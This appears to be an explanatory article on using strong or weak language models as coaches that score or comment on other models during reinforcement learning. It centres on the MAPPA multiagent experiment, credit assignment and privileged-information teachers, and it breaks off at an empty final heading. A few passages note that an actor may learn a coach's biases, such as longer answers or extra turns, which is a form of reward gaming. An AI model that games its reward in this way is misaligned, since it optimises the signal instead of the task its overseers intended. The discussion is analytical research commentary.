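# Strong or weak models as feedback coaches for training language models

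## Actors, coaches and what makes a coach strong or weak

Developers now train many language models with the help of other language models. One model, the actor, attempts tasks such as answering a question, writing a program, or working through a long job in which it runs commands and reads files. Another model, the coach, scores or comments on what the actor did, and a training algorithm uses that feedback to change the actor. Researchers also call the coach a judge, critic, mentor or reward model. Developers use the coach only during training, but it may have to assess hundreds of thousands of actions, so its price matters.

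Suppose a team wants to train an agent to fix software bugs and needs a model to score 100,000 of the agent's actions. The team could use an expensive frontier model or a cheap small one. Anthropic's frontier model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, costs $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) read and $40 per million written. Its small model, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, costs one eightieth as much, at $0.10 and $0.50, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. If each assessment requires reading 10,000 tokens and writing 500, the total is about $10,000 with the frontier model and $125 with the small one.

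Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe facing this choice in *Apertus 1.5*, when they trained two open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which occupies four computing nodes, to build a fixed set of scored responses. A further stage needed fresh scores during training. For the smaller actor, this meant about 2.9 million judgements, covering twelve responses to each of 242,688 prompts. They switched to a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters for that stage, which fits on one node and had done at least as well on three public tests of judging.

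### One turn of the training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and writes by sampling from those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) outlines an algorithm that samples outputs from the model, rates them, and optimises the model against the ratings.

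In each turn of the loop, the actor receives a situation (a prompt, plus whatever has happened so far) and produces an action, which may be a whole answer or a single command in a longer job. The coach reads both and returns a score, say from 0 to 10. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, commonly the average score of comparable attempts, to get the advantage. If four attempts to fix the same bug score 8, 5, 5 and 2, the average is 5 and the advantages are +3, 0, 0 and −3. The algorithm then adjusts the actor's parameters slightly, making the +3 attempt more likely in similar situations and the −3 attempt less likely. The two attempts with zero advantage don't contribute to the update. The loop then repeats with the updated actor.

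In the notation of the field, the advantage of action *a* in situation *s* is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the total reward the actor can expect if it takes that action and then carries on as usual, and V is what it can expect if it simply acts as usual from the start. The update to the parameters θ is

Δθ = α · A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the actor gives to the action, the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest, and α is a small step size. A positive advantage moves the parameters along that direction and a negative one moves them back.

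Training depends on the coach's ability to tell apart the actions its actor produces. A coach that scores every action two points too low does no harm, because the baseline falls by the same two points. A coach that gives every action a 7 teaches the actor nothing, however sophisticated it is, because every advantage is zero.

The name "coach" goes back to work with human trainers. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to cross a grid without stepping on green cells, and to rate each step from −50 to +50. In the last of three rounds, every dog took the same mediocre route. People whose dog had performed badly in earlier rounds rated its first step +9.8 on average. The same step averaged −18.3 among people whose dog had been mediocre and −10.8 among those whose dog had performed well.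 The trainers were rating improvement over the dog's current habits, which is roughly what an advantage measures. The researchers therefore built an algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), that uses the human rating directly in the update instead of a computed advantage, and they used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and written feedback

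An outcome reward scores only the end result of an attempt. Where a program can check that result, the team needs no coach. In the reinforcement-learning stage of Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran generated code against test cases, rewarding the code only if it passed every test. These rewards are hard to dispute, but they carry little information. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the amount at one bit per attempt in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*.

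Training on the final result alone is a problem for long tasks. A bug-fixing agent might take thirty actions, finding the right file on the fourth, writing a correct patch on the twentieth, and deleting a configuration file on the twenty-ninth. The tests fail, and an update based on that failure makes all thirty actions less likely, including the correct patch. Good actions appear more often in successes than in failures, so training will favor them over enough attempts, but this can take a great many runs of a slow and expensive agent.

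A process reward scores each action separately. A coach could give the patch a 9 and the deletion a 0, and one failed attempt would supply thirty usable scores. But few intermediate steps have a known correct answer, so somebody has to judge whether opening a given file was sensible. When a model makes that judgment, its competence directly affects what the actor learns.

Even thirty scores leave out what the actor should have done instead. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent in a grid world that should go right and then up towards a key. A score for the move it made cannot convey that. They let a coach send advice during training, such as a direction or a sub-goal, and then trained the agent to act without it. Their agents learned new tasks with about a twentieth of the human supervision that simpler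 reinforcement-learning methods needed.

With language models the advice can be ordinary prose. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, calculate that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whereas a comment of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry up to 17,600. They acknowledge that the second figure is only an upper limit, and most of that capacity is irrelevant because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. Their experiment is better evidence. It gave one feedback model the same grading criteria for both scoring and writing guidance. A copy of the actor reads the guidance alongside the original prompt, and training moves the actor, which sees only the prompt, towards the copy's token probabilities.

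With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B as actor and a frozen copy of it as coach, training on the coach's scores raised the actor's result on WildBench, a test of open-ended requests, from 17.6 to 18.4. Training on the coach's guidance raised it to 21.8. Guidance beat scores on most tests, but when OpenAI's GPT-4o coached the same actor, scores did slightly better on the AlpacaEval benchmark, 38.2 against 37.4.

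"Coach" now has more than one meaning. Some researchers use it for a model that scores every step, while Ye and colleagues use it for a model that writes guidance. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) describes a coach that is trained while the actor stays frozen.

### Three meanings of "weak"

A "weak" coach can be one that has fewer parameters, is worse at solving the task, or is worse at judging attempts at it. Only the coach's judgments enter the training loop, so its size and problem-solving skill matter to the extent that they predict how well it judges, which they do loosely.

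The Apertus team's comparison shows how loosely a model's size is related to its strength as a coach. The figures are percentages of cases in which the judge preferred the better response, averaged over each test's categories.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.5 | 76.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 79.1 | 65.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.0 | 76.5 | 83.3 |

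The smallest model scores highest, though its lead on RewardBench 2 is negligible, and the largest model is better there at spotting factual errors (80.4 against 77.9). The smallest model is also the newest, which probably explains much of its lead. Which model counts as larger also depends on whether one compares total or active parameters. The "A22B" in the first name means that the model activates only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token.

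Smaller models can judge nearly as well as larger ones. Among the 16 judges in *SLMJury* (2026), the best 14-billion-parameter model matched the reference verdicts 89.55 per cent of the time, and a 4-billion-parameter model matched them 87.81 per cent of the time. Of 13 judges that could answer either immediately or after long reasoning, 8 were more accurate on mathematics when they answered immediately, and 8 were more accurate on general tasks when they reasoned first. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a noisy relation between a judge's parameter count and how sharply it discriminates, with some very large models doing modestly and some mid-sized ones doing well.

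Problem-solving skill is a better guide. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models which solve more problems also judge better on average. Yet even on problems they had solved correctly, models picked the wrong one of two answers in 14.9 to 35.2 per cent of cases, where guessing would be wrong half the time. Being able to solve a problem evidently does not guarantee that a model will use that ability when it judges someone else's attempt. A judge's strength also depends partly on the information it is given. When the prompt included the correct answer, strong and weak solvers alike judged with close to 95 per cent accuracy.

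Accuracy is a crude summary, since a coach can err by rejecting good actions or by accepting bad ones. Youden's index, the acceptance rate for good actions minus the rate for bad ones, takes both errors into account.

### Weaker than the actor, or weaker than the best coach available

Claims that "a weak coach is enough" tend to conflate two questions: whether a coach can be weaker than the actor it trains, and whether it can be weaker than the best coach the team could get. The first matters most at the frontier, where a developer's newest model may have no stronger model to learn from. It also matters for human oversight, since people increasingly have to supervise systems that outperform them. The second is mainly about budget, and it arises even for a tiny actor that any commercial model could outperform.

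A team can always use a copy of the actor as coach, so a coach that judges worse than the actor is also worse than the best available coach. If the weaker coach is good enough, the team doesn't need the best available one. The reverse doesn't follow, because a mid-sized coach may be adequate for a small actor but useless for a frontier one.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that a weak critic need not solve the task, supply the answer or find every error. It only has to give comments that help a stronger model revise, and it gives new ones as that model changes. Apertus 1.5 is a poor second example, even though its 27-billion-parameter judge scored a 70-billion-parameter actor, because the judge may be the more capable model. It is newer and comes from another family, and Xu and colleagues did not test how well the actor judges.

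Evidence from coaches at the actor's own level is easier to interpret. In a final stage, Xu and colleagues trained the smaller Apertus model on written comments about how its responses could better follow the project's published charter. They tried both the 27-billion-parameter judge and the actor itself as commentators. The actor followed the charter more closely when trained on its own comments, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent against 67.4 per cent with the judge's, but its mathematics performance fell by roughly 3 per cent, and they kept the outside judge.

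Ye and colleagues found something similar with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. With written guidance from GPT-4o, presumably the better judge, the actor scored higher than with guidance from a frozen copy of itself on held-out prompts like those used in training (78.2 against 77.1), but slightly lower on all four other benchmarks. GPT-4o also graded those four benchmarks, which if anything should have favoured the actor it had coached. The differences are small, and neither experiment proves that coach strength is unimportant. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports gains from judges much larger than the actor. But both experiments show that a coach no stronger than its actor can produce real improvement.

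### The argument for a weak coach

In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) make the general case for expecting this, which can be broken into the following steps.

1. The coach has more information than the actor had. The actor chose its command before knowing what would happen; the coach reads the command together with the error message it produced, and perhaps a later result or a reference answer. This is information asymmetry.
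2. The coach's task is easier. It has to assess one action that is already on the page, while the actor had to find a good one among countless possibilities. This is task asymmetry.
3. A weak coach's scores therefore point the right way on average. It will misjudge individual actions, but better actions will tend to get higher scores than worse ones, and so the updates will tend to improve the actor.
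4. What a stronger coach adds is lower noise. Its scores scatter less around the right value, so the actor needs fewer attempts to learn the same thing, and training is faster.

The argument is weakest in moving from its second step to its third. The two asymmetries make coaching easier than acting, but coaching can still be too hard for a particular model, and an error message helps only a coach that understands it.

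The argument also depends on the phrase "on average". A score combines the true quality of the action, random scatter and systematic error. Averaging reduces the scatter, so if single scores are typically off by 2 points at random, the mean of 100 independent scores is typically off by 0.2. It does not reduce systematic error. If a coach adds a point for every long answer, the extra point remains however many scores are averaged, and the actor will learn to write at length. If weak coaches differ from strong ones mainly in scatter, the fourth step holds and a team can trade coach quality against training time. If they also differ in systematic error, more training with the weak coach may take the actor further in the wrong direction. The following sections compare these steps with experimental results, starting with the experiment from which Li and colleagues drew the argument.

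## The experiment behind the claim: scoring every action of a team of agents

Li, Ren and Yan wanted to train several models at once to work as a team, and the question of how strong the coach must be came up along the way. They call their method MAPPA, short for multiagent systems with per-action process rewards from AI feedback. Every agent is an actor with its own parameters. According to their project page, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task* (2026), this lets the agents specialise, whereas training one model hard on one skill often damages its other skills because all of them share the same parameters.

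Outcome rewards work poorly for teams because a failed run gives every agent the same bad score, including those that did their jobs. Runs are also slow, since one can involve dozens of actions and take minutes or even hours. MAPPA therefore uses process rewards, with a coach that scores every action of every agent.

### The teams and their coach

Li and colleagues trained two kinds of team, each with three agents that always act in the same order. In the mathematics team, MathChat, a Problem Solver reasons through a competition problem, a Code Executor writes and runs Python to check the solution, and a Verifier gives the final answer. The other team works on DSBench, a benchmark of data-science tasks in the style of Kaggle competitions. Its Data Engineer cleans the data, its Modeler fits a statistical model, and its Analyst uses that model to predict outcomes for unseen data. These agents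 pass on their work as files in a shared folder.

For each action, the coach reads the agent's role, the input the agent received, what the agent wrote, and the output of any code it ran, including error messages. Sometimes the coach also sees the correct answer. The coach then scores the action from 0 to 10. Under the mathematics prompt, it rates how helpful the action was to the team, given the agent's role and the information the agent had.

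In one problem the coach evaluated, the Problem Solver had to count rectangles inside a regular twelve-sided figure. It saw that the diagonals of such a rectangle must be diameters of the surrounding circle, which is the key to the solution. It wrongly added that the diameters must be perpendicular. After testing this against an example, it dropped the mistaken condition, but then dropped the correct idea too and got stuck. The coach gave it 8 out of 10, mostly for correcting itself, while an outcome reward would have been zero. The right score depends on how much this kind of reasoning helps on other problems, which the coach could not check.

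In another evaluation, the Data Engineer was preparing medical records for predicting strokes. It created two new variables after fixing the list of columns to process, so its code discarded both without an error message. The coach found the bug by understanding the code and scored the action 6. A weaker model might well have missed it.

### From scores to updates

Li and colleagues train the agents with an algorithm called REINFORCE++. It divides each score by ten and subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from the original model:

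r_t = c_t − 0.01 · D_t

Here c_t is the rescaled score for action t, and D_t measures how far the actor's probabilities have moved from those of the untrained model. An agent may take several turns, so the algorithm credits each action with its own reward plus those of all the agent's later actions, a sum known as the return-to-go:

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

If a Code Executor takes three turns and scores 4, 6 and 9, then, ignoring the penalty, its returns are 1.9, 1.5 and 0.9. (Adding up scores also adds up their random errors.) Finally, the algorithm subtracts the average return μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, both calculated over all agents and all tasks in the batch:

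Â_t = (G_t − μ) / σ

This is the advantage that enters the update, along with a limit on how far one batch can shift the probability of any action.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a more common choice, compares several attempts at the same prompt. Li and colleagues rejected it because agents later in the sequence don't face the same situation in each attempt. The Problem Solver may write a sound draft in one attempt and a muddled one in the next, so a difference between the Code Executor's two scores may reflect the drafts rather than its own work. Training one agent at a time, with the earlier agents frozen, would solve this, but it would require separate runs for each agent and prevent the agents from adapting to each other.

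Averaging over the whole batch doesn't make the situations comparable either, because it compares a Modeler's work on one dataset with an Analyst's on another. Li and colleagues rely on the coach to correct for these differences, so that a 7 means equally good work whatever the agent started with. This is harder than ranking attempts at one task. If the coach scores only one agent or one kind of task too harshly, averaging doesn't remove the error from the advantages.

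The agents' average scores did diverge. After 11 passes through the DSBench training tasks, the Analyst averaged 7.24 on the test tasks and the Data Engineer 5.09. If scores in the training batches were similar to these and the agents took the same number of turns, a typical Analyst action would have had a positive advantage and a typical Data Engineer action a negative one.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, analyse what such a mismatch does to training. They find that the typical squared size of agent k's updates grows with the factor

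(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that agent's own rewards. Normalising each agent's rewards separately fixes the factor at 1. In their experiments this improved on standard GRPO by 5.6 per cent in mathematics and 15.2 per cent in search tasks, and largely removed sudden jumps in the size of the updates. They used outcome rewards, so their results don't prove that MAPPA's training was unstable. They do suggest that normalising over all agents was a risky choice, and that GRPO can work for teams despite the objection about differing situations.

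The return-to-go can also reward agents for taking more turns. Scores are never negative, so an extra turn can only add to the returns of earlier turns, apart from the small drift penalty. An agent that needs three mediocre turns can therefore receive a higher return for its first turn than one that finishes well in a single turn. In one mathematics run, the Code Executor made more tool calls as training went on, although this may instead be because the coach gave higher scores to answers checked with code.

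### Who is to blame for a missing file

Li and colleagues illustrate credit assignment with X_test.pkl, a file of cleaned test data that the Data Engineer must save for the Analyst. Suppose the Data Engineer saves only the training files. The Modeler can still fit and save its model, but the Analyst's code crashes when it tries to load X_test.pkl. An outcome reward would penalize all three agents, and a careless coach would blame the Analyst because the error appeared there.

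MAPPA's coach can see which files exist and which agent should have saved them. In Li and colleagues' *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, the Data Engineer scores 3 out of 10 in this example, the Modeler 8, and the Analyst 6, with the verdict that the Analyst was not at fault. They add in a post on the forum LessWrong, *how to train any multiagent systems end to end from ai*, that this scoring requires no counterfactual rollouts, which are reruns of the task with one action changed.

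The coach's actual prompt is less consistent. It does instruct the coach to blame the Data Engineer if X_test.pkl is missing. But its scoring scale assigns 2 to 3 points when code crashed because of an earlier agent's failure, and 4 to 5 when an agent tried but its code had errors. An Analyst whose code crashed because of another agent therefore scores lower than one that wrote faulty code. Read literally, the scale could even give the Data Engineer 6 or 7, the range for code that ran and saved most of the files.

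The difference could reverse the Analyst's update. A simplified example has a batch of three actions, one per agent, and omits the penalty and the division by σ.

| Agent | Score in the example | Advantage | Score if the Analyst gets 2.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer | 3 | −2.7 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Modeler | 8 | +2.3 | 8 | +3.5 |
| Analyst | 6 | +0.3 | 2.5 | −2.0 |

Under the scale, the Analyst receives the largest penalty of the three, even though it was right to try to load the file. Li and colleagues reproduce four of the coach's evaluations at length, but none involves a crash that wasn't the fault of the agent that hit it, so it is unclear how often the coach followed the scale rather than the instruction to trace the fault. A strong model may resolve the contradiction sensibly, while a weaker one might just apply the scale.

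The prompt also caps the Analyst's score based on the quality of the final predictions. If their typical error exceeds half the range of the values, the Analyst can score at most 4. The cap applies only to the Analyst, even though poor predictions may come from badly cleaned data or a badly chosen model.

### When the trail is less clear

A missing file leaves an unusually clear trail. In general, crediting an action means asking what would have happened otherwise. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, defines the credit of action a relative to an alternative a′ roughly as

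Δ = E[ R(with a) − R(with a′) ]

where R is the final reward and both versions start from the same state and continue under the same rules. Measuring Δ directly means restoring that state and running both versions. A judge's score is only a stand-in until someone checks it against such reruns. Zhang also shows that a text log may be insufficient in principle. If something relevant is missing from it, the same log can be consistent with one world in which the action helped and another in which it did harm.

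Models have also been poor at assigning blame in practice. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 agent teams. Three experts identified the agent responsible and the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They each spent 23 to 31 hours on this and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that, on the part of this dataset that comes from a hand-built team, OpenAI's GPT-4o found the right agent in 59.77 per cent of cases and the right step in 6.90 per cent. The gap between finding the agent and finding the step matters for MAPPA, because a coach that blames the right agent for the wrong action will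 discourage an action that did not cause the failure.

Models are better at locating the source of a failure when they have more information. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's input and a description of the system. The standard method identified the agent at fault in 65.9 per cent of cases and the step at fault in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and the description, these figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. Rerunning parts of the task to test suspected mistakes raised the figure for steps to 33.3 per cent.

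The coach's strength mattered as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did better than the smaller Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, even though Chen and colleagues gave them all the same kind of record. This supports the information-asymmetry half of the argument for weak coaches but undercuts its conclusion, because a fuller record did not make the smaller models as good as the larger ones. These models are no longer current, and picking one decisive step from a long log is harder than checking whether a Data Engineer saved its files. But the hope is to extend MAPPA to dozens of agents working on scientific research, where the coach's task would be much more like picking out that decisive step.

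Li and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. A coach that scores each action separately criticises everything that could have been better, without knowing which faults affected the result. They propose a remedy called reward backpropagation, which they have not tested. The coach would first give each action a score p_t without seeing the outcome. It would then start from the outcome and work backwards, asking how much of it the last agent's action explains and passing the unexplained part to the agent before. The final reward would be

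f_t = α · p_t + β · Δ_t

where Δ_t is the share of the outcome that the coach attributes to step t, and α and β set the weight of each part. The shares should add up to roughly the value of the outcome.

In the missing-file example, the coach would place little blame on the Analyst for trying to load the file, none on the Modeler, and nearly all on the Data Engineer. The coach subtracts in words rather than numbers, explaining what part of the failure remains to be accounted for. This makes the method flexible but heavily dependent on the coach's judgment. If the coach wrongly accepts the Analyst's crash as a full explanation, it will assign no blame to the agents that acted earlier.

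### What the training achieved

Li and colleagues trained mathematics teams from models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. They tested the teams on 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 32 from the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), with four attempts at each problem. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter team in which each agent saw only the previous agent's output, and only the Problem Solver saw the question. The gains below are relative to the same team before training, and the last column converts them into numbers of attempts.

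| Team | Test | Gain in percentage points | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | AIME | 5.0 | 6 of 120 |
| 1.5B | AMC | 17.2 | 22 of 128 |
| 4B | AIME | 17.5 | 21 of 120 |
| 4B | AMC | 7.8 | 10 of 128 |
| 4B, limited view | AIME | 5.8 | 7 of 120 |
| 4B, limited view | AMC | 3.9 | 5 of 128 |

Each result comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint (a saved version of the team) separately for each test. They acknowledge that this may inflate the results. With 120 attempts, about half of them correct, a score has a standard error of up to 4.6 points from chance. If ten checkpoints were equally good, the highest-scoring one could be expected to score up to 7 points above its true level. The smaller gains in the table could therefore come largely from selecting the best checkpoint. The two gains of about 17 points are too large for that explanation,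 so the training very probably did improve the mathematics teams.

The data-science results are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues trained on 64 tasks and tested on six others, with 24 test runs at each evaluation. The team of agents completed 12 runs before training (50.0 per cent), 16 after 11 passes through the training tasks (66.7 per cent), and 14 after 21 passes (58.3 per cent). The headline gain of 16.7 points therefore represents four more completed runs, measured at a peak chosen by looking at the test results. Even without that selection, the standard error of the difference would be about 14 points if the runs were independent.

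The abstract also reports that quality improved by up to 47 per cent. This figure is the relative fall in average error on regression tasks, which predict a number, from 23.2 to 12.3 per cent. Li and colleagues count a failed run as an error of 50 per cent, and the number of successful regression runs rose from five to seven out of eight. Among successful runs alone, the error fell only from 7.1 to 6.9 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the two additional successful runs.

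After the peak, success on classification tasks fell back to its starting level, while success on regression tasks held up. The coach had scored regression work higher throughout. With so few runs, the decline might be chance, but it would also be expected if the agents had learned the coach's preferences.

All of these comparisons are with an untrained team, so they show what training with MAPPA added, but not whether scoring every action works better than training the same team on final results. Zhang similarly concludes that the numbers support the method with this coach and this design, but don't establish that per-action scoring is generally preferable.

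### A prediction about weak coaches

In their discussion of these results, Li and colleagues write that they "expect weaker models to also function as coaches". After naming the two asymmetries, they describe the advantage of a strong coach as mainly quantitative. Models such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 would give appropriate scores in more situations, but they write that weaker coaches "would still provide directionally correct feedback, but with higher variance."

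The experiment did not include a weak coach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash coached the mathematics teams, and a larger Gemini model coached the data-science team. It is unclear which larger model was used, because the paper's configuration table lists Gemini 3 Pro but the public code, *MAPPA*, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. The code also gives the Code Executor two turns instead of the paper's five and lists eight held-out data-science tasks instead of six, so rerunning it would not exactly repeat the published experiment.

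All of these coaches were far more capable than the small models they trained, so the experiment doesn't test whether a coach can be weaker than its actor. It does provide a little evidence on whether a team needs the best coach available, because the mathematics teams improved with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not the strongest model on offer. But Li and colleagues did not train the same teams with a stronger coach, so it is unknown how much more, if at all, they would have improved with one. Comparing the mathematics and data science results can't answer this, because the tasks and the length of training also differed.

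The coaches also had help with the most important assessment, that of the last agent. The prompts give the coach the correct answer when it assesses the Verifier, and the measured quality of the predictions when it assesses the Analyst, although Li and colleagues present MAPPA as a method that needs no correct answers. The last agent's score was therefore partly an outcome reward. Sun and colleagues found that strong and weak solvers judge with nearly the same accuracy when the prompt includes the correct answer. A weak coach might thus have assessed the Verifier well but the Problem Solver badly, because there is no answer key for the Problem Solver's unfinished reasoning.

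Just before their prediction, Li and colleagues say that coaching requires strong logical reasoning, enough context to hold full transcripts, and the ability to interpret tool output. This fits poorly with the idea that a weak coach differs from a strong one mainly by making more random errors, since a model that can't interpret a tool's output will probably misjudge it the same way each time.

On LessWrong they were more cautious and listed "how weak can the coach be before this breaks down?" as unresolved. Their later work doesn't appear to have answered the question. The abstract of the *MAPPA* version listed for the ICLR 2026 conference has the same headline results and no comparison of coaches. A follow-up on the same data-science pipeline, *Agent-as-a-Coach*, gives the coach a memory of its past scores and tools for detecting its own biases. In preliminary experiments, performance on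 classification tasks rose when performance on regression tasks fell, and vice versa, as the coach tried to rebalance them. The follow-up's abstract reports no test with a weaker model as coach.

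## What the coach sees that the actor does not

Information asymmetry between a coach and its actor can take four forms. The coach may have the outcome of an action, because it reads the log afterwards. Its input may include the work of other agents. It may also have facts about the environment that the actor has to discover, such as where an object is, or a reference answer, such as a worked solution or a set of hidden tests. The actor gets some of this information soon after acting, but it never gets other parts.

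| Extra information | Example | When the actor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the action (hindsight) | The error message from a script | Usually at its next step |
| Other agents' work | The files a teammate saved | When the system passes them on |
| Hidden state of the environment | The location of a mug in a simulated house | Only by searching |
| Reference answer | A worked solution | Never |

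Li and colleagues rest their argument mainly on the coach's hindsight, writing that it observes tool output and other feedback "that agents cannot see". Yet in MAPPA each agent receives the output of the code it runs. A Data Engineer has up to three turns, so it can read the error from its first script before it writes the second. The prompts also show all three data-science agents which files are in the shared folder, so the Analyst can tell as well as the coach can that X_test.pkl is missing. Much of the coach's advantage is therefore that it judges an action with information the actor will have one step later. But the actor never sees the output of its last turn, or the correct answers that the coach sometimes receives.

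Seeing even one step further than the actor did is still useful. Before running a script, an agent has to foresee a division by zero, while afterwards the error message identifies the line that failed. But the actor reads the same message, so it could usually judge its own earlier action the same way. Hindsight is a good reason to expect a copy of the actor to be a useful coach, but a weaker reason to expect this of a less capable model, which may understand the message less well than the actor.

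### Scores and corrections

Suppose an agent has to fetch a mug from one of three closed cabinets. The mug is in cabinet A in 50 per cent of games, in B in 30 per cent and in C in 20 per cent. Only the coach knows where it is, and it gives 10 points if the agent opens the right cabinet first and 0 otherwise. Over many games, opening A first averages 5 points, B 3 and C 2. Training will lead the agent to open A first, which is the best it can do without knowing the location.

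More generally, let s be what the actor sees, u the hidden facts and a the action. Then

E_u[ Q(s, u, a) ] = Q(s, a)

where the average runs over the hidden facts that are possible given s. The actor can't see u, so its choice of action can't depend on u, and over many attempts every action meets the same mix of lucky and unlucky circumstances. The cost is noise. The score for opening A is either 10 or 0, a standard deviation of 5 points, even though the coach never makes a mistake. A coach that knew only the odds would give A a steady 5.

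Corrections have a different effect. If the coach names the cabinet that the agent should have opened, and the agent learns to imitate these corrections, it will open A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. It will then find the mug at the first attempt in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 per cent of games, whereas always opening A would find it in 50 per cent. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves more generally that, under a standard imitation loss, an actor can at best match its teacher's average behaviour over the hidden information, and part of the loss never goes away. Training can therefore make the actor less certain where the hidden information helps the teacher most.

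Imitation can also miss useful behaviour. Suppose a note on the fridge gives the mug's location. The agent should read it, but a teacher that already knows the location never would, so the corrections never include reading the note. Scores can fail here too, because a coach that scores actions by whether it would have taken them itself will give reading the note a 0. The averaging argument holds only if the coach rates how much an action helps an actor that lacks the hidden facts. MAPPA's mathematics prompt roughly does this by instructing the coach to consider the information the agent had.

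Li and colleagues suggest extending MAPPA so that the coach also writes the action an agent should have taken, and the agent trains on it. They expect this to speed up learning but somewhat reduce exploration. The agents would also train on corrections they could not have worked out themselves, particularly where the coach has the correct answer.

### The realizability gap

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) measure this problem in *Better than Your Teacher*. In their method, Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege (LEAP), an actor attempts tasks, and a teacher model that sees the hidden state corrects the actor's reasoning and actions in the failed attempts. The actor trains on these corrections, and the cycle repeats.

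The realizability gap measures how far the teacher's actions are from anything the actor could have chosen. In the notation above, it is

ε = max_π (1/T) · Σ_t E_π ‖ π_E(· | s_t, u_t) − π*(· | s_t) ‖₁

Here π_E is the teacher, π* is the best policy that sees only s, and T is the number of steps. The expectation is over the situations that a policy π reaches, and the maximum is the gap for the π that makes it largest. The double bars mean the sum of the differences in probability over all actions, which is 0 if the teacher and π* agree completely and 2 if they have no action in common. In the mug example, they agree when the mug is in A, which is half of the games, and disagree completely in the rest, so the gap is 1.

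Choudhury and Sodhi then prove that, after N rounds of training, at least one of the resulting actors satisfies

J(π)/T ≥ J(π_E)/T − H · (ε + γ_N)

J is the total reward, so the left side is the actor's average reward per step. H reflects how much reward the actor can lose by departing from the teacher's action, and γ_N is the average shortfall of the learning procedure after N rounds. A teacher with more information performs better, which raises J(π_E), but ε also tends to rise. The bound is only a lower limit on the actor's average reward, so a large gap doesn't prove that the actor will do badly.

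Choudhury and Sodhi compared teachers that used different amounts of privileged information in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent moves around a simulated house and completes tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The success rate was 73.1 per cent with the least privileged information, 91 per cent with an intermediate amount and 5.22 per cent with the most. Their standard prompt tells the teacher to use what it knows without revealing it. The teacher should teach a sensible search, such as looking first where mugs usually are, rather than send the agent straight to the mug.

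The best actor, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B, completed 91.8 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks. Its teacher, GPT-4o, completed 65.7 per cent when tested without the privileged information it had while writing the corrections. The comparison shows how much that information helped in training. In the two other environments, the actor only slightly outperformed GPT-4o, with 61.8 against 58.4 per cent in web shopping and 71.8 against 71.3 per cent in command-line coding.

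When Llama-3-8B received the hidden facts and corrected its own attempts, its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 65.7 to 82.1 per cent, a large gain without a stronger teacher. This is good evidence that extra information can substitute for extra capability, at least when the information is as decisive as the location of an object. It doesn't show that a coach weaker than the actor would have been enough.

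In a separate comparison, training the actor to imitate the corrections raised its success rate from 68.6 to 96.4 per cent. Two methods that only taught it to prefer the corrected action to its own reached 74.3 and 87.1 per cent. Corrections can thus be very effective when the teacher keeps them within the actor's abilities.

Another way to keep them within reach is to show the actor the teacher's answer and let it write its own. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with imitation, using a teacher with 27 billion parameters and an actor with 0.8 billion. Imitation lowered the actor's results by 2.5 points on language and video benchmarks unlike the training data. The paper's method puts a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong one from the actor into the prompt, without saying which is which, and rewards the actor for solving the problem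 itself. Together with two other additions, this raised results on the same benchmarks by 6.8 points. The small actor lacked capacity rather than a hidden fact, but the difficulty was similar because it could not reproduce the teacher's behaviour.

### A copy of the actor as its own coach

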